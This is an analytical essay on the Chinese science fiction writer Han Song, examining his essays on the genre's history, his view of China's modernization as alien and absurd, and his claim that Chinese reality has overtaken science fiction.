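# Han Song's essays on Chinese science fiction and absurd modernization

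## Han Song, his essays and the history of Chinese science fiction

Han Song (born 1965) is one of China's best-known science fiction writers and a senior journalist at Xinhua, the state news agency. Since 2000 he has also written essays about the genre, in which he argues that Chinese science fiction is a response to modernization, meaning China's drive since the late nineteenth century to gain the science, industry and institutions of the rich powers. He argues that Chinese people have experienced modernization as foreign, forced on them and at times absurd. Scholars in the United States, France and Taiwan have used the essays to interpret Han's fiction and the dark, experimental work of his contemporaries.

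### A science fiction writer inside the state news agency

Han comes from Chongqing, in south-western China, and began writing in 1982. He studied English and journalism at Wuhan University from 1984 to 1991, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Han Song*, and then became an editor and contributor at *Oriental Outlook Weekly*, a government-owned magazine. By 2011 he was deputy director of Xinhua's external department and of its central news-gathering centre, according to the author's note to *生命的颤音* ("The Vibrato of Life"), a preface he wrote for another writer's stories. Blair (2017) called him a senior executive of the agency in *The force behind an ascending star*. Han won China's Galaxy Award for science fiction six times, according to the biographical note published with his speech *Han Song* in the newsletter Pekingnology.

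Han has spent much of his working life helping Xinhua produce the official account of China's modernization. He has also come across material that most readers never see. Huang's (2025) *「幻境」與「科幻境」* ("Illusory Realms" and "Sci-Fi Realms") quotes Han's preface to *Subway* (2010), his novel about underground trains and the end of the world. Han writes there that the subway sometimes makes him despair, often only after he encounters information that other people do not know or have overlooked.

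The same job limits what he can publish and forces him to "observe much and say little", in the words of PEN America's *Han Song*. Aloisio, in *Han Song*, a French survey of Han's themes, adds that many of his writings remain unpublished because of their subjects. "My Country Does Not Dream", a story about a state that drugs its citizens so that they work and shop in their sleep, has circulated only online. The authorities once emptied Han's official account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and he could not access it for several weeks.

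So his view of the genre carries weight, because he knows the official language of progress and has reason to be careful with it. But it is still a practitioner's view. Readers can check his history of the genre against the work of literary scholars, which does not always support its details.

### The essays

*Imagination Manifesto*, the earliest of them, is a book that Aloisio calls a collection of theoretical articles. Aloisio dates it to 1999 and Huang to 2000. In it, Han argues that centuries of "feudal totalitarianism" taught Chinese people to avoid mistakes instead of seeking excellence, and he concludes that a society that has removed every possibility of error has almost certainly lost the possibility of innovation too. Aloisio reads this as criticism of schools and social conformity, and also of politics, because the Chinese phrase for "making a mistake" has political connotations.

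Many of Han's fellow writers wanted science fiction to be "harder", meaning stricter about its science, and the magazine *Science Fiction World* encouraged them. Han grants that this was good for a country short of scientific spirit, but he thinks writers pushed it so deliberately that it continued to confine the imagination. His counter-example is *Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio*, Pu Songling's classic collection of stories about ghosts and fox spirits, which Han considers the greatest work of fantastic literature. Han argues that Pu broke boldly with reality and so won an astonishing freedom inside a very conservative culture.

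Elsewhere in the book he asks Chinese authors to bring at least part of science fiction back to Earth from alien worlds, because Chinese society has so many unsolved problems. The two demands seem hard to combine, but Pu's ghosts suggest how Han meant to do it, by having writers break with reality to see it better. He also applied the idea to reporting. In 2001 he and a Xinhua colleague, Li Ziliang, published a book on a valley in Yunnan where villagers heard a ghost army pass at night. They interviewed witnesses, consulted the national earthquake bureau, and concluded that the most likely cause was magnetic minerals that record and replay sound. Han still maintained that people who lose their sense of mystery become crippled.

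"Attitude Is One Weapon for Transcending Absurdity" followed in 2004. Absurdity is Han's word for a senselessness in Chinese public life that passes as normal or even sacred. Aloisio cites a copy of the essay that the web portal NetEase posted on its technology channel on 7 July 2005. Scholars disagree about which of Han's early texts is the source of a much-quoted sentence, in which he says that science fiction lets him explore Chinese people's cunning and meanness in a technological civilization. Aloisio credits it to the 2004 essay, while Jia Liyuan, a scholar who also writes science fiction as Fei Dao, credits it to *Imagination Manifesto*.

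Han's best-known essay outside China, "Chinese Science Fiction: A Response to Modernization", appeared in English in the American journal *Science Fiction Studies* in March 2013. The contents list in Paper Republic's *Science Fiction Studies* (2013) credits translators for the pieces by Liu Cixin, author of *The Three-Body Problem*, and by Jia, but none for Han's. Han had studied English, so he may well have written the essay in English himself.

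In January 2022, Han gave a speech at the technology company Tencent about reality coming to resemble science fiction. That December, the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* published his essay *站在新起點上的「中托邦」* ("Sinotopia at a New Starting Point") (Han, 2022). He had heard the word "Sinotopia" in a conversation in 2011, as a name for a China that is neither plain utopia nor plain dystopia. He probably wrote the essay before the speech, because in the essay Chengdu is still bidding for the 2023 World Science Fiction Convention, while in the speech he announces that Chengdu won the bid at the end of December 2021.

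| Date | Text | Place of publication | Language and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | *Imagination Manifesto* | Book, Sichuan People's Publishing House | Chinese; known abroad through scholars' quotations |
| 2004 | "Attitude Is One Weapon for Transcending Absurdity" | Online | Chinese; known abroad through scholars' quotations |
| 2010 | "Dangxia Zhongguo kehuan de xianshi jiaolü", on anxiety about reality in current Chinese science fiction | *Nanfang wentan*, no. 6 | Chinese; known abroad through scholars' quotations |
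| 2012 | "A New Beginning" | Afterword | Known through scholars' quotations |
| March 2013 | "Chinese Science Fiction: A Response to Modernization" | *Science Fiction Studies* | English; whole text in the journal |
| January 2022 | Speech at Tencent | The book *Future Habitat*; Pekingnology | Whole text in English |
| December 2022 | Sinotopia essay | *Twenty-First Century* | Whole text in Chinese |

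### Revivals and silences since 1902

In the 2013 essay, Han tells the history of Chinese science fiction as a series of starts and interruptions, beginning with Liang Qichao's unfinished 1902 novel *The Future of New China*. Liang was a political reformer living in exile after the Qing court crushed his movement, and he believed that a new kind of fiction could make a new kind of citizen. His novel opens in 2062 with a Dr Kong lecturing on sixty years of successful reform. In the same decade, the young Lu Xun, later China's most famous modern author, translated Jules Verne and recommended science fiction as a way to spread scientific knowledge.

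These writers worked in a country under foreign pressure. Han told Blair that much of the earliest science fiction simply imagined how China would become "a very, very strong country". In the same article, the literary historian Nathaniel Isaacson cites Wu Jianren's *New Story of the Stone*, in which Shanghai hosts a world expo and global summits. Isaacson says the narrative then falls apart because people at the time could not imagine such things happening.

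Lu Xun also links this first wave to the May Fourth tradition, the critical, science-minded writing of the 1910s and 1920s, named after student protests in Beijing on 4 May 1919. Its writers, chief among them Lu Xun, wanted science and democracy for China and attacked inherited habits of obedience. Although these writers championed science, the critic David Der-wei Wang holds that realism became the only acceptable way to write and that science fiction was among the forms that disappeared. Wu Yan, a science fiction scholar, reports Wang's view in his introduction to Science Fiction Studies' *Special Issue on Chinese Science Fiction* (2013), but adds that researchers have since found a great many science fiction works from the Republic of 1912 to 1949, so more was written in those decades than scholars long assumed.

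Han places the next revival in the 1950s, after the Communist Party had founded the People's Republic. It came with a government campaign to "march towards science". According to Wei, a researcher at Chongqing University, the state treated the genre as a branch of popular science meant to serve national construction. Wu adds that under Soviet theory, writers had to show how a scientific mind imagines its way to a discovery and portray a communist future free of class struggle. Most of them had no idea how scientists thought, and they struggled to build a plot without conflict between people, so they mainly wrote short stories for children. Even this stopped during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies of socialism, which Han describes as a period of silence.

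After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping made modernization the state's central aim, and science fiction returned from 1978 as the government took a renewed interest in science. This time some authors did more than popularize science. Zheng Wenguang, a leading writer of the older generation, proposed a "science fiction realism" that would reflect real life like a refracting mirror instead of a flat one.

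The revival ended within a few years. In the 2013 essay Han recalls the attacks on the genre in Party newspapers in 1983, the year the Party opened a campaign against "spiritual pollution", its term for harmful ideas in culture, many of them Western. Wu describes an earlier attack on *A Strange Fossil Egg*, a 1978 picture book, based on a story by Ye Yonglie, in which dinosaurs return to life. A palaeontologist accused the story of pseudoscience. The charge was dangerous because Marxism counted as the only correct science, so anything pseudoscientific could count as anti-communist. Zhan (2014), in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* ("The Transformation of Chinese Science Fiction in the Early 1980s"), traces a long quarrel in those years over whether the genre belonged to science or to literature. Zhan finds that after the campaign the surviving writers turned towards more artistic and humanistic work, though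 their work became somewhat less imaginative.

Each revival in this history came with a campaign or policy to modernize the country, but modernization did not always bring a revival. Economic reform went deeper in the second half of the 1980s, yet the genre stayed in a slump. Wei's study of stories from 1984 to 1990 shows that these years still mattered, because authors wrote more than before about the confusion and social problems that modernization was bringing. It seems that state enthusiasm for science gave authors room to publish and the experience of modernization gave them something to write about, though not always at the same time.

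Han says the recovery began in the 1990s. Wu attributes it to the government, which began to shift its attention from ideological control to economic growth within two years of the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The recovery produced what Song Mingwei, a literary scholar based in the United States, calls the New Wave, the experimental and often dark science fiction that Chinese authors have written since 1989. Han and Liu Cixin both belong to it. Aloisio points out that the label can refer either to authors who started their careers around 1990 or to a younger group born around then.

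Critics were slow to notice Chinese science fiction. Song (2016), in *再現「不可見」之物* ("Representing the 'Invisible'"), dates their interest to 2010, when Fudan and Harvard universities held a conference on the literature of the new century. Mo Yan and Yu Hua, two of China's most celebrated novelists, attended. In The Wire China's *Mingwei Song on the New Wave of Chinese Science Fiction* (2021), Mingwei Song recalled that Han Song and Fei Dao were the "awkward outsiders". Fei Dao compared science fiction to a lonely hidden army, lying in wait on a moor that few people cared about. He said that a few generals might some day charge out and change everything, or the army might go on amusing itself until it died out.

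Liu completed his *Three-Body* trilogy that same year, and officials were soon courting the genre. In the Sinotopia essay, Han notes that Beijing's Party secretary and mayor attended the China Science Fiction Convention in 2021, that a vice-governor of Gansu province spoke at a festival in Dunhuang, and that cities competed to build science fiction industrial parks. He connects all this with national rejuvenation, a theme he traces to 1840, the time of the First Opium War, and calls the basic thread of Chinese science fiction.

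Other writers see a similar link between the genre and national power. The novelist Wang Jinkang, on a panel with Han excerpted in Science and Technology Daily's *科幻创作如何讲好中国故事* (2026), said that the centre of world science fiction has almost always moved to whichever country leads in science and technology. Han calls the boom in Chinese science fiction a great achievement of the Communist Party and says that without Deng's reforms there would be no *Three-Body* and no Han Song. He remembers going hungry as a child, and asks why anyone who cannot eat their fill would want to imagine the future.

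## Why the essays call China's modernization alien and absurd

Han is grateful for economic growth, but in the essays he describes modernization as deforming people. In the 2013 essay he blames this on what China took from abroad, and in the 2004 essay on habits that Chinese people had long before modernization.

### "Alien entities"

In the central passage of the 2013 essay, Han claims that science, technology and modernization did not grow out of Chinese culture, and compares them to "alien entities". He says China must adopt them anyway because it has to live with Western ideas of progress, and that people who adopt them turn into "monsters". This puts science fiction writers in a contradictory position, because the genre came to China from the West along with the science. A writer who wants to warn readers about the alien entities has to use one of them.

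Han had said almost the same thing in 2011 to Chitralekha Basu, who profiled him for China Daily. He told her that China wants the power and development of Western societies although its ethos is different, and that "fast-track development does not agree with core Asian values". He also said he often felt a crisis coming in the West, which could not sustain itself on its present values. Basu presents him as a nationalist who worries that the Western model may not be the best for China. So part of his complaint is that China is painfully changing itself to resemble societies that may be in trouble themselves.

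He had already inverted this relationship in *Red Star over America*, his 2000 novel about a declining United States in 2066. In the novel, China is going to save America through the board game go. Aloisio reads this as a reversal of the May Fourth slogan that Western science and civilization would save China.

Han's argument starts from the claim that technology is foreign to China, which is too broad as history, since Chinese craftsmen printed books and made gunpowder long before Europeans did. The claim is more plausible for modern science and factory industry, which reached China in the nineteenth century together with foreign gunboats. But foreign origin alone does not explain why an import would turn the people who use it into monsters. Han needs examples to support that part of his argument, and he takes most of them from other writers' fiction.

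### A farm, an examination and a flattery machine

The most useful example is "Yiyu" (meaning "foreign land"), a story by He Xi, whom critics often group with Han, Liu Cixin and Wang Jinkang as the four leading writers of their generation. It is set on a farm where time runs faster than it does outside, so crops ripen sooner. But everything else on the farm speeds up too, including the insects, which grow into monsters. The same process produces the extra harvests and the monsters, so nobody can have one without the other. This connects progress to monstrosity in Han's argument and explains why he does not simply recommend keeping the benefits and refusing the harm.

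The story supports a slightly different argument from Han's, though. Speed causes the trouble on the farm, and a home-grown technology that sped up time would breed the same insects. Han himself often complains about pace. His line that China "is being ripped apart at an accelerated pace" appears in ChinaFile's *The Fantastic Truth About China*, and he calls the people who live through the change from poor to rich and from rural to urban the "torn generation". If pace is the problem, equally fast modernization could hurt people in any country.

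Han discusses the farm again in the Sinotopia essay, where he asks how Chinese science fiction has described the country's rise. Han suggests, in the form of a question, that in "Yiyu" and another story He Xi uses physics to create a "special pilot zone", almost a country within a country. The phrase recalls the special economic zones where Deng Xiaoping's government first tested market reforms. Han does not say whether the experiment succeeds, but he no longer mentions the insects.

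The 2013 essay also gives two shorter examples. Dingdingchong imagines that people must pass an examination to get permission to die, and Pan Jiazheng, a hydraulic engineer who also wrote fiction, imagines a machine for flattery. Both are good jokes about bureaucracy, but they fit the idea of alien entities poorly because they add new equipment to old habits. Chinese emperors chose officials by examination for more than a thousand years, and flattery was also common in China before Western science arrived.

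Han also uses his own *Subway*, whose central image he explained to Basu as a metaphor for urban China, "moving at high speed and never stopping", where people stand face to face and never get to know each other. The train seems to offer shelter, but it carries everyone towards a future that nobody can know or control. In one part of the book, the train no longer stops at stations, and a young man who climbs forward from carriage to carriage finds some passengers aging within minutes and others eating human flesh. At the front, the passengers have regressed into apes and even smaller creatures, which eat him. Aloisio reads the novel as a criticism of China's headlong race to modernize, with the Chinese, and humanity more widely, as passengers against their will.

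The image also had a more ordinary source. In an interview that Huang quotes, Han recalls his shock on first riding the subway, a strange kind of transport that seemed to pack the whole Chinese people into one carriage. He told Aloisio that the passengers on Beijing's crowded trains looked very much like rats to him.

### An absurdity older than the machines

Han's 2004 essay "Attitude Is One Weapon for Transcending Absurdity" hardly relies on the West to explain the absurdity of Chinese life. He says this absurdity differs from the kind in Franz Kafka's fiction, where characters wake up as insects or stand trial without learning the charge. Han describes the Chinese kind as a habit of five thousand years that continues beneath the prosperity and all the talk about the internet.

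Han seems to differ from Kafka in how his characters react to absurdity. Kafka's heroes usually notice that something is wrong and wear themselves out seeking an explanation, while Han's characters take the absurd as normal, so none of them asks for one. Huang discusses at length a good example from the opening story of *Subway*, in which a clerk fills in forms every night and believes that a single mistake could bring down his office building, then the city and finally the world. He thinks his job is the most important and most dangerous there is.

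But Han did not know Kafka well when he made the comparison. Huang reports Han as saying that he had read only *The Metamorphosis* before he wrote *Subway*, which came out six years after the essay. Han said he finished the rest of Kafka's stories after completing the novel, and that Kafka influenced him considerably only then. Aloisio traces the Kafkaesque side of Han's fiction to Kōbō Abe, whose novel *The Woman in the Dunes* is one of Han's favourite books. So the 2004 essay is weak evidence about Kafka, and Han uses the comparison mainly to claim that Chinese absurdity has its own history.

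Younger writers also call China absurd, but without tracing the absurdity through its long history. Chen Qiufan, author of a novel about workers who process electronic waste, speaks in the ChinaFile article of "the absurd reality of contemporary China" and says that writers need science fiction to express its extremes of beauty and ugliness. Han's version is harder to test, because a habit that has lasted five thousand years can explain almost any event in Chinese history. It also leaves less room for reform, although the title of his essay suggests that he thinks a writer's attitude can do something about the absurdity. A later interview with Han, whose title translates as "The world is as absurd as we ourselves are", was printed in a Hong Kong collection of his stories in 2019.

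### The "new ignorance"

Han's sentence about cunning and meanness in a technological civilization, which Jia Liyuan finds in *Imagination Manifesto* and Aloisio in the 2004 essay, also contains the phrase "a new ignorance". Han means that the technology and wealth China had gained over the previous century brought an ignorance of their own. The first Chinese champions of science fiction had hoped for the opposite. In the 1903 preface to his translation of Jules Verne, Lu Xun promised that science in the form of fiction would give readers knowledge to "break down legacy superstitions".

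"My Country Does Not Dream" shows what he may have in mind. Radio waves make the citizens work and shop at night, while the members of a "Committee of Darkness" stay awake and run the country. In the morning the citizens remember none of it, so they are the only people who do not know how they produced an economic miracle. Aloisio calls the story a nightmare vision of the boom and notes that Han wrote it several years before the government began promoting its "Chinese Dream" slogan in 2013.

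Han offers a more everyday explanation in the *Manifesto*. He writes that the Chinese excel at acting in unison but are not used to acting differently, and that people repeat yesterday every day without a single change. New machines do little to break this routine and may make it more efficient. This is also why he wanted science fiction to return from alien worlds to China's unsolved problems. He called for a "literature of the technological age", which he defined by its greater care for human feeling and the human spirit, and warned that it should not become a world of purely technical operations.

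### Foreign or inherited?

The essays give two different origins for the trouble. If modernization is an alien entity that turns people into monsters, people were presumably better before it arrived, and China should import less of it, or import it more slowly. But if absurdity is five thousand years old, people were no better before modernization, and China should change faster, as the May Fourth writers wanted.

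Jia reconciles them in "Gloomy China", his 2013 article on Han's fiction. In the passage that Huang cites, Jia describes Han's text as a growing monster that twists its way forward, produced by blending modern technology with the "inherent logic of five thousand years" in the so-called Eastern spirit. On this reading, neither the technology nor the old logic is monstrous until the two are combined. This fits the flattery machine, which gives an old habit the power of new equipment, and also the clerk and his forms.

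Han came close to the same idea in the afterword to his 2012 novel *High-Speed Rail*, published between the interview with Basu and the 2013 essay. He writes that, by some accounts, China's fast trains are a jumble of Japanese, German, Swedish and French technology mixed with Chinese inventions. Bewildered by this, he asks what the thing is, who its passengers are, and whether they are aliens. Here the train is strange because nobody can say where it comes from. That describes most modern technology better than "alien entities" does, and it also better suits the word "monster", since many legendary monsters are made from parts of different animals.

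*Subway* contains a similar mixture. A character explains that humans began changing into another species in the West, and that the change then spread to the East and became worldwide, though people in China were rather late to notice. Huang takes this to mean that Western modernity ultimately alienates people from themselves. But Huang also shows that Han borrows here from a story by the Japanese author Shinji Kajio, in which creatures who look like ordinary people live unnoticed among them, so the change comes from daily life as well as from abroad.

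Jia's solution is the best available, but it comes from a critic, and Han does not set it out in either essay. It is also slightly too broad, because nearly everything in a modern Chinese city combines something imported with something inherited, and most of it is not monstrous. Jia's formula does not explain which combinations go wrong, or why.

### Is Chinese culture one thing?

Both essays and Jia's reconciliation depend on the assumption that Chinese culture stays the same for a very long time. This is the weakest part of the argument. The "core Asian values" that Han mentioned to Basu would have to include those of Japan, which was modernizing rapidly in the late nineteenth century. That is why Chinese reformers went there to study, and why Liang Qichao first came across Verne's novels in Japanese. Values that all Asian cultures share can hardly explain why modernization was so painful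 in China.

Han's own examples also weaken his argument. In *Imagination Manifesto* he blames feudal rule for stifling the imagination, yet Pu Songling, his model of imaginative freedom, lived under it. Han explains that Pu spent his life trying to pass the imperial examinations and wrote his strange tales out of frustration when he failed. This is plausible, but it means that the same institutions could produce both conformity and its opposite. The May Fourth writers, who attacked Chinese tradition, also belong to Chinese culture, and Han is one of their heirs.

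Huang comes closest to answering the objection. In Huang's reading of *Subway*, a century of Western influence on China's politics, economy and thought has tangled China and the West together so thoroughly that no author could present "China" as having a fixed essence. This reading fits the novel well, since it is often impossible to tell what in it is Chinese, Western or even human. It fits the essays less well, because the *Manifesto* states, in a line Huang also quotes, that Chinese culture has an inborn tendency towards mysticism, which is a claim about an essence.

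Other scholars explain the same fiction without relying on national culture. Ren Yijiang, a lecturer at Xuzhou University of Technology, argued in 2022 that *Subway* criticizes how technology itself estranges people from one another, and that it carries on the humanism of May Fourth literature. That criticism could apply to any city with a subway. In *I hope they really evolve into a different species from us*, Suoranta reads Han's 2014 story "Submarines" as challenging the popular idea that modern people only need to return to nature, and as drawing attention to the links between environmental problems and class politics. Neither reading refutes Han, who may well think that class and technology matter. But if these explanations work for his stories, he needs to say what an ancient national character adds to them.

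European literature supports the same conclusion. A scientist makes a monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which the genre historian Brian Aldiss called the first science fiction novel, and Shelley did not think of science as foreign. Huang does find that Western science fiction tends to present ghosts and magic as things reason can eventually explain, while Han often leaves them unexplained. That may be a real difference in how the two literary traditions tell stories about modernization, but it does not show that modernization itself is any more alien to the Chinese.

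Han does not think the Chinese are worse than anyone else. In a remark that Aloisio takes from The World of Chinese's *The 3 Generals of Chinese Sci-Fi*, Han said he did not believe that human beings had got rid of their innate evil. Technology had only repressed it, he said, and a spark of chaos would bring out the worst in Chinese people and Westerners alike. He could still think that Chinese institutions and habits are unusually absurd, which the remark doesn't address. The remark, in which technology represses evil, also fits awkwardly with the 2013 essay, in which technology turns people into monsters.

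Ken Liu, who translated two volumes of Liu Cixin's trilogy, warns foreign readers against seeing Chinese science fiction through "Western dreams and hopes and fairy tales about Chinese politics". An essay by a Chinese author about five thousand years of absurdity is easy to read that way.

### The writers who disagree

Han acknowledges that not all his colleagues share his gloom. His 2013 essay describes Liu Cixin and Wang Jinkang, the two authors critics most often group with him, as optimists. According to the ChinaFile article, many recent stories also offer hopeful visions in which technology solves China's problems. The writer Xia Jia, who earned the first doctorate on Chinese science fiction, divides her colleagues into those who feel powerless, those who trust human ingenuity to win in the end, and those who watch "the absurdities of life" with irony.

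An optimistic story about technology is still a response to modernization, so it doesn't contradict the claim in Han's title. But if two of the three most prominent authors do not share his claim about monsters, that claim is his own judgement of modernization, and he cannot attribute it to the genre as a whole.

But the optimists' books are not always cheerful. When Han and his friends explained Chinese science fiction to an Australian scholar in 2011, they pointed to novels by Liu about a Chinese century. Yet in the Sinotopia essay, Han describes *Three-Body* as the story of a disaster that starts in China's ultra-leftist years and spreads across the universe. Its heroine sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later reveals Earth's position to hostile aliens. Han also asks whether Wang's *Ant Life* shows that a beautiful new world is possible under authoritarian rule.

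Han's tone has varied with his audience. In 2017, speaking to Blair for China Daily, he called early science fiction a mirror of Chinese society and modernization, and said it had helped rejuvenate a very long civilization. He had given the same newspaper the line about alien entities six years earlier.

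## Why the essays say reality has overtaken science fiction

In a 2010 essay on anxiety about reality in Chinese science fiction, Han wrote that China's reality is more science-fictional than science fiction, a line he has often repeated. In the Sinotopia essay, he recalls saying it to Mark Harrison, an Australian scholar of "China's futures", over a meal in Beijing in January 2011. Harrison agreed and suggested an English version, "China is more than science fiction". He had just come from Shanghai, where the new district of Pudong looked to him like the future and the older side of the river like the present.

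Two months later, Han told Basu that being a journalist in China is like living in a science fiction world. He said that most mainstream literature looks to the country's past, while science fiction looks to the future, "and in China, the future is now". The title of the 2013 essay similarly presents the genre as a response to modernization, which must have begun first.

### Too fast for writers, too strange for realism

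Han argues that China changes faster than writers can invent, and that ordinary realism cannot record what is happening there.

In *Reality has become increasingly science fiction-like*, his January 2022 speech at Tencent, Han says he sometimes feels that "things that should happen tomorrow are happening tonight". He supports the claim about speed with news from the previous year: a flood killed people in the subway of a provincial capital, runners froze to death in a marathon, drones filmed elephants walking into a city, millions of people experienced power rationing for the first time, and somebody sold more than ten billion yuan of goods online in one night.

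The list is odd for this purpose because floods, cold and power cuts are old troubles, and only the drones and the online sale needed recent technology. The year seems like science fiction because all of this happened in one country, which is better evidence that China is modernizing unevenly than that it is modernizing quickly. Han had noticed the unevenness by 2011, when he called China "both a pre-industrial and a post-industrial culture". Song quotes a passage from *Subway* that illustrates this, in which surveillance cameras the size of bees fly through a future city while the cars, for lack of oil, run on coal stoves on the back seat.

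Han's reputation as a prophet also fits badly with the claim about speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese science fiction's subversive politics* (2012) credits him with predicting the destruction of the Twin Towers. In *Red Star over America*, published a year before the attacks of September 2001, terrorists strike during a go match at the World Trade Center, the sea rises and the towers collapse. In the Tencent speech, Han quotes a line from his novel *Hospital*, "the whole world has become a hospital", and says the pandemic seems to be making it real. In both cases the fiction came first, so reality caught up with it rather than overtaking it. The New York novel is also not very impressive as a forecast, since Basu mentions two more of Han's stories with destruction on that scale, and a writer who imagines so many catastrophes will sometimes be right.

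Gizmodo's *China's most popular science fiction is about a world ruled by China* notes that Western authors commonly make the same complaint, calling it impossible to write about the near future because technology moves too quickly. It presents Chinese authors as the exception, saying that most of them still boldly predict a world in which China is the only superpower, which is nearly the opposite of what Han says.

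Ash's *Stranger than Science Fiction* argues that realist literature in China is often "toothless" and that science fiction can do what realism cannot. Ash's first reason is that censors are less strict with such an indirect form. The second is that a country that has squeezed so much change into a few decades can seem "a little sci fi" itself. If censorship is the problem, science fiction is only a disguise and realism could describe China well enough whenever the censors allowed it, but if the problem is the country itself, realism would fail even without censors.

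Han appears to value science fiction both for its freedom from censorship and for its realism. Cigarini (2020), in *Pandemic and the (Fanta)scientific*, quotes *Imagination Manifesto* on the genre's ability to "maximize the space of expressive freedom", and PEN America describes it as his outlet in a job that keeps him quiet. But "The Association of SARS Survivors", a story he wrote in 2003 about terrorists who create new viruses to attack China, never appeared in print because it might have caused panic. The genre's freedom is therefore only relative, and Han needs the second reason as well. His colleague Chen Qiufan gave that reason in 2012, when he called science fiction the greatest realism of the present because it could depict the reality that mainstream literature had left out.

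### What is left for writers to do

If China is already science-fictional, science fiction would seem redundant, because a reporter like Han could simply describe the country. Han told Basu that many people dismissed the genre anyway as "unreal and inconsequential", because it could not solve real-life problems.

In his 2012 afterword, "A New Beginning", Han writes that China became the world's second-largest economy largely through cheap labour, and that it has no Stephen Hawking or Steve Jobs. He asks whether this has something to do with science fiction. On this view, China has the speed of science fiction but lacks the imagination that the genre is supposed to supply. He had made the same complaint more than a decade earlier in *Imagination Manifesto*. SF Encyclopedia quotes him as writing there that the People's Republic "will not produce a Bill Gates" unless the public supports and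 accepts imaginative fiction.

Han gives no evidence that science fiction produces physicists or founders of companies. Wang Jinkang observes that the centre of the genre follows the leading scientific power, which suggests that scientific strength may encourage science fiction rather than the reverse. The complaint is also out of date. In the Sinotopia essay, Han lists a landing on the far side of the moon, a Mars probe and Chinese supercomputers among the achievements of the following decade, and cheap labour alone can hardly explain those.

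Han gives a more convincing answer in his 2014 story collection, where he calls science fiction a literature of dreams and a kind of utopia, but one that rests on a certain reality and is not just wild fancy. He feels lucky to have met it in such a special age, because it lets him dream of more worlds. On this view, the writer does not have to stay ahead of events. Fiction can describe what else might have happened in a science-fictional country, while a reporter is limited to what did happen. In the Tencent speech, Han says that he and others visited schools and found that urban and rural teenagers differed in their dreams as well as their knowledge. He thinks such dreams give people power to define the future.

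The pandemic led him to a third answer, that science fiction should stop its own stories from coming true. In February 2020, with Wuhan under lockdown, he published a newspaper essay with this plea in its title. He listed several works about epidemics and argued that people who had read them would have been more vigilant when the first signs appeared. But he also said that putting a science fiction writer in the Wuhan mayor's place "might have been even worse". In an interview the same month, he said that this epidemic differed from earlier ones because industrialization, urbanization and globalization had together produced it. This makes the pandemic part of his argument about modernization and extends that argument beyond China.

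If frightening stories are meant to prevent what they describe, the 2010 line implies that they have failed. Whenever reality catches up with one, either the warning was too weak or nobody listened.

A month later Han seemed to doubt that writers could warn anyone. On 23 March he wrote on Weibo that he had not taken the subway for two months, that spring was in full bloom, and that more than ten thousand people around the world would never change into their summer clothes. He added that science fiction writers "cannot even imagine" what was about to happen. This is the strongest form of the 2010 claim, and it undermines the newspaper essay, because writers cannot warn of something they cannot imagine. But it was a personal post, written in a bad month. Four days later he suggested, probably not in earnest, that the virus worked by changing the flow of time and that the researchers should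 have included physicists.

### The speech at Tencent

By 2022 science fiction had come to matter. Han told his audience at Tencent that property developers wanted to build communities in a science fiction style, that owners of stone factories were asking science fiction writers to design exhibitions, and that the genre had appeared in school entrance exams. He thought this was partly because people had run out of new topics in reality.

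He then says that science fiction creates concepts. He credits the genre with predicting mobile phones, the internet, artificial intelligence and self-driving cars, and with inventing the metaverse, a shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting. He says it also creates man-made wonders, such as moon bases and chains of satellites bright enough to replace the starry sky, and worlds where people are free from the usual limits of time, space, the body or the will. He says companies search restlessly for traces of all this in reality to make money from it.

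One of his examples of freedom in space is a folded city that would let people of different classes live together. This sounds like Hao Jingfang's well-known story "Folding Beijing", but in that story the classes take turns on the same ground, and the poorest get it only at night. In the Sinotopia essay, Han describes the story as a metaphor for the gap between rich and poor in China. Anyone in the hall who knew the story could have taken his cheerful example as a joke.

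The second half of the speech is less flattering to a technology company. Han names five features of a science-fictional age and gives some advice on each. Most of the advice is about what it means to be benevolent, because the event's theme was technology for good.

| Feature | Han's example | His advice |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Free travel around the solar system, flying cars and a world full of intelligent robots have not arrived on time | Distrust dreams that people proclaim loudly; going slowly, or not acting at all, can be kind |
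| Uncertainty | *Jurassic Park*, where a small malfunction can bring down the whole system | Take nothing for granted and imagine the extremes |
| Incompleteness | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where a supercomputer answers the ultimate question with "42" | Give up trying to control everything; build trust |
| Fragility | *The Three-Body Problem*, where nothing is invincible; smart cars that hackers took over in tests | Stay humble and alert |
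| Transience | He Xi's "Yiyu", with its accelerated farm and its monsters | Deal with after-effects, sometimes before making anything new |

Han feels that tomorrow's events are happening tonight, so it is surprising that he also describes the future as delayed. He does not explain how it can be both early and late, but he describes both in terms of schedules. Flying cars did not arrive as "scheduled", and at the end of the speech he says the future does not follow "our schedules". He seems to conclude that the future arrives out of order. The pandemic came before anyone was ready, and flying cars have still not come. This view is more accurate than the 2010 line, though less memorable. It also allows for the people left out when the future is described only as arriving early, since Han says that demand for basic necessities is still growing while demand for the newest technology is not.

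Han Song remarked in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that intelligent robots "remain far off." Machine intelligence has since spread much faster as software than in robots.

Han closed with the suspicion that the future "may have become an independent life form" that is speeding up its invasion of reality in its own way. He said technology was becoming another such life form, able to evolve by itself, and that human survival might depend on whether technology and the future could learn to treat each other kindly.

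Nothing else in the speech supports the literal claim that technology is alive. A hacked car shows only that technology can fail or that criminals can misuse it. As an image, though, living technology marks a change in Han's thinking. In 2013 he saw technology as alien to China because it came from the West. In the speech he sees it as alien to everyone, so he no longer needs a fixed Chinese culture to explain why it disturbs people. But a future that runs itself also removes the human responsibility he assigned in the 2020 pandemic essay, which blamed people's inattention and hinted at officials' failings.

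### The Sinotopia essay, in earnest or in irony

The Sinotopia essay describes a future that someone controls. At the dinner in 2011, Han asked Harrison who was shaping China's future. Harrison said the simplest answer was the Chinese Communist Party, and Han advised him to study the psychology of China's leaders.

Han writes that ten years on, China seems to have really become a Sinotopia. His long list of evidence includes that the state, which once strictly limited births, now encourages second and third children, that a Chinese woman has boarded the space station, and that the country has aircraft carriers, its own satellite navigation and an income per head above 10,000 dollars. He says people feel as if they were watching the stories of the 1950s come true. The state had wanted those stories to serve as popular science, so here too reality is following fiction, specifically the official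 kind.

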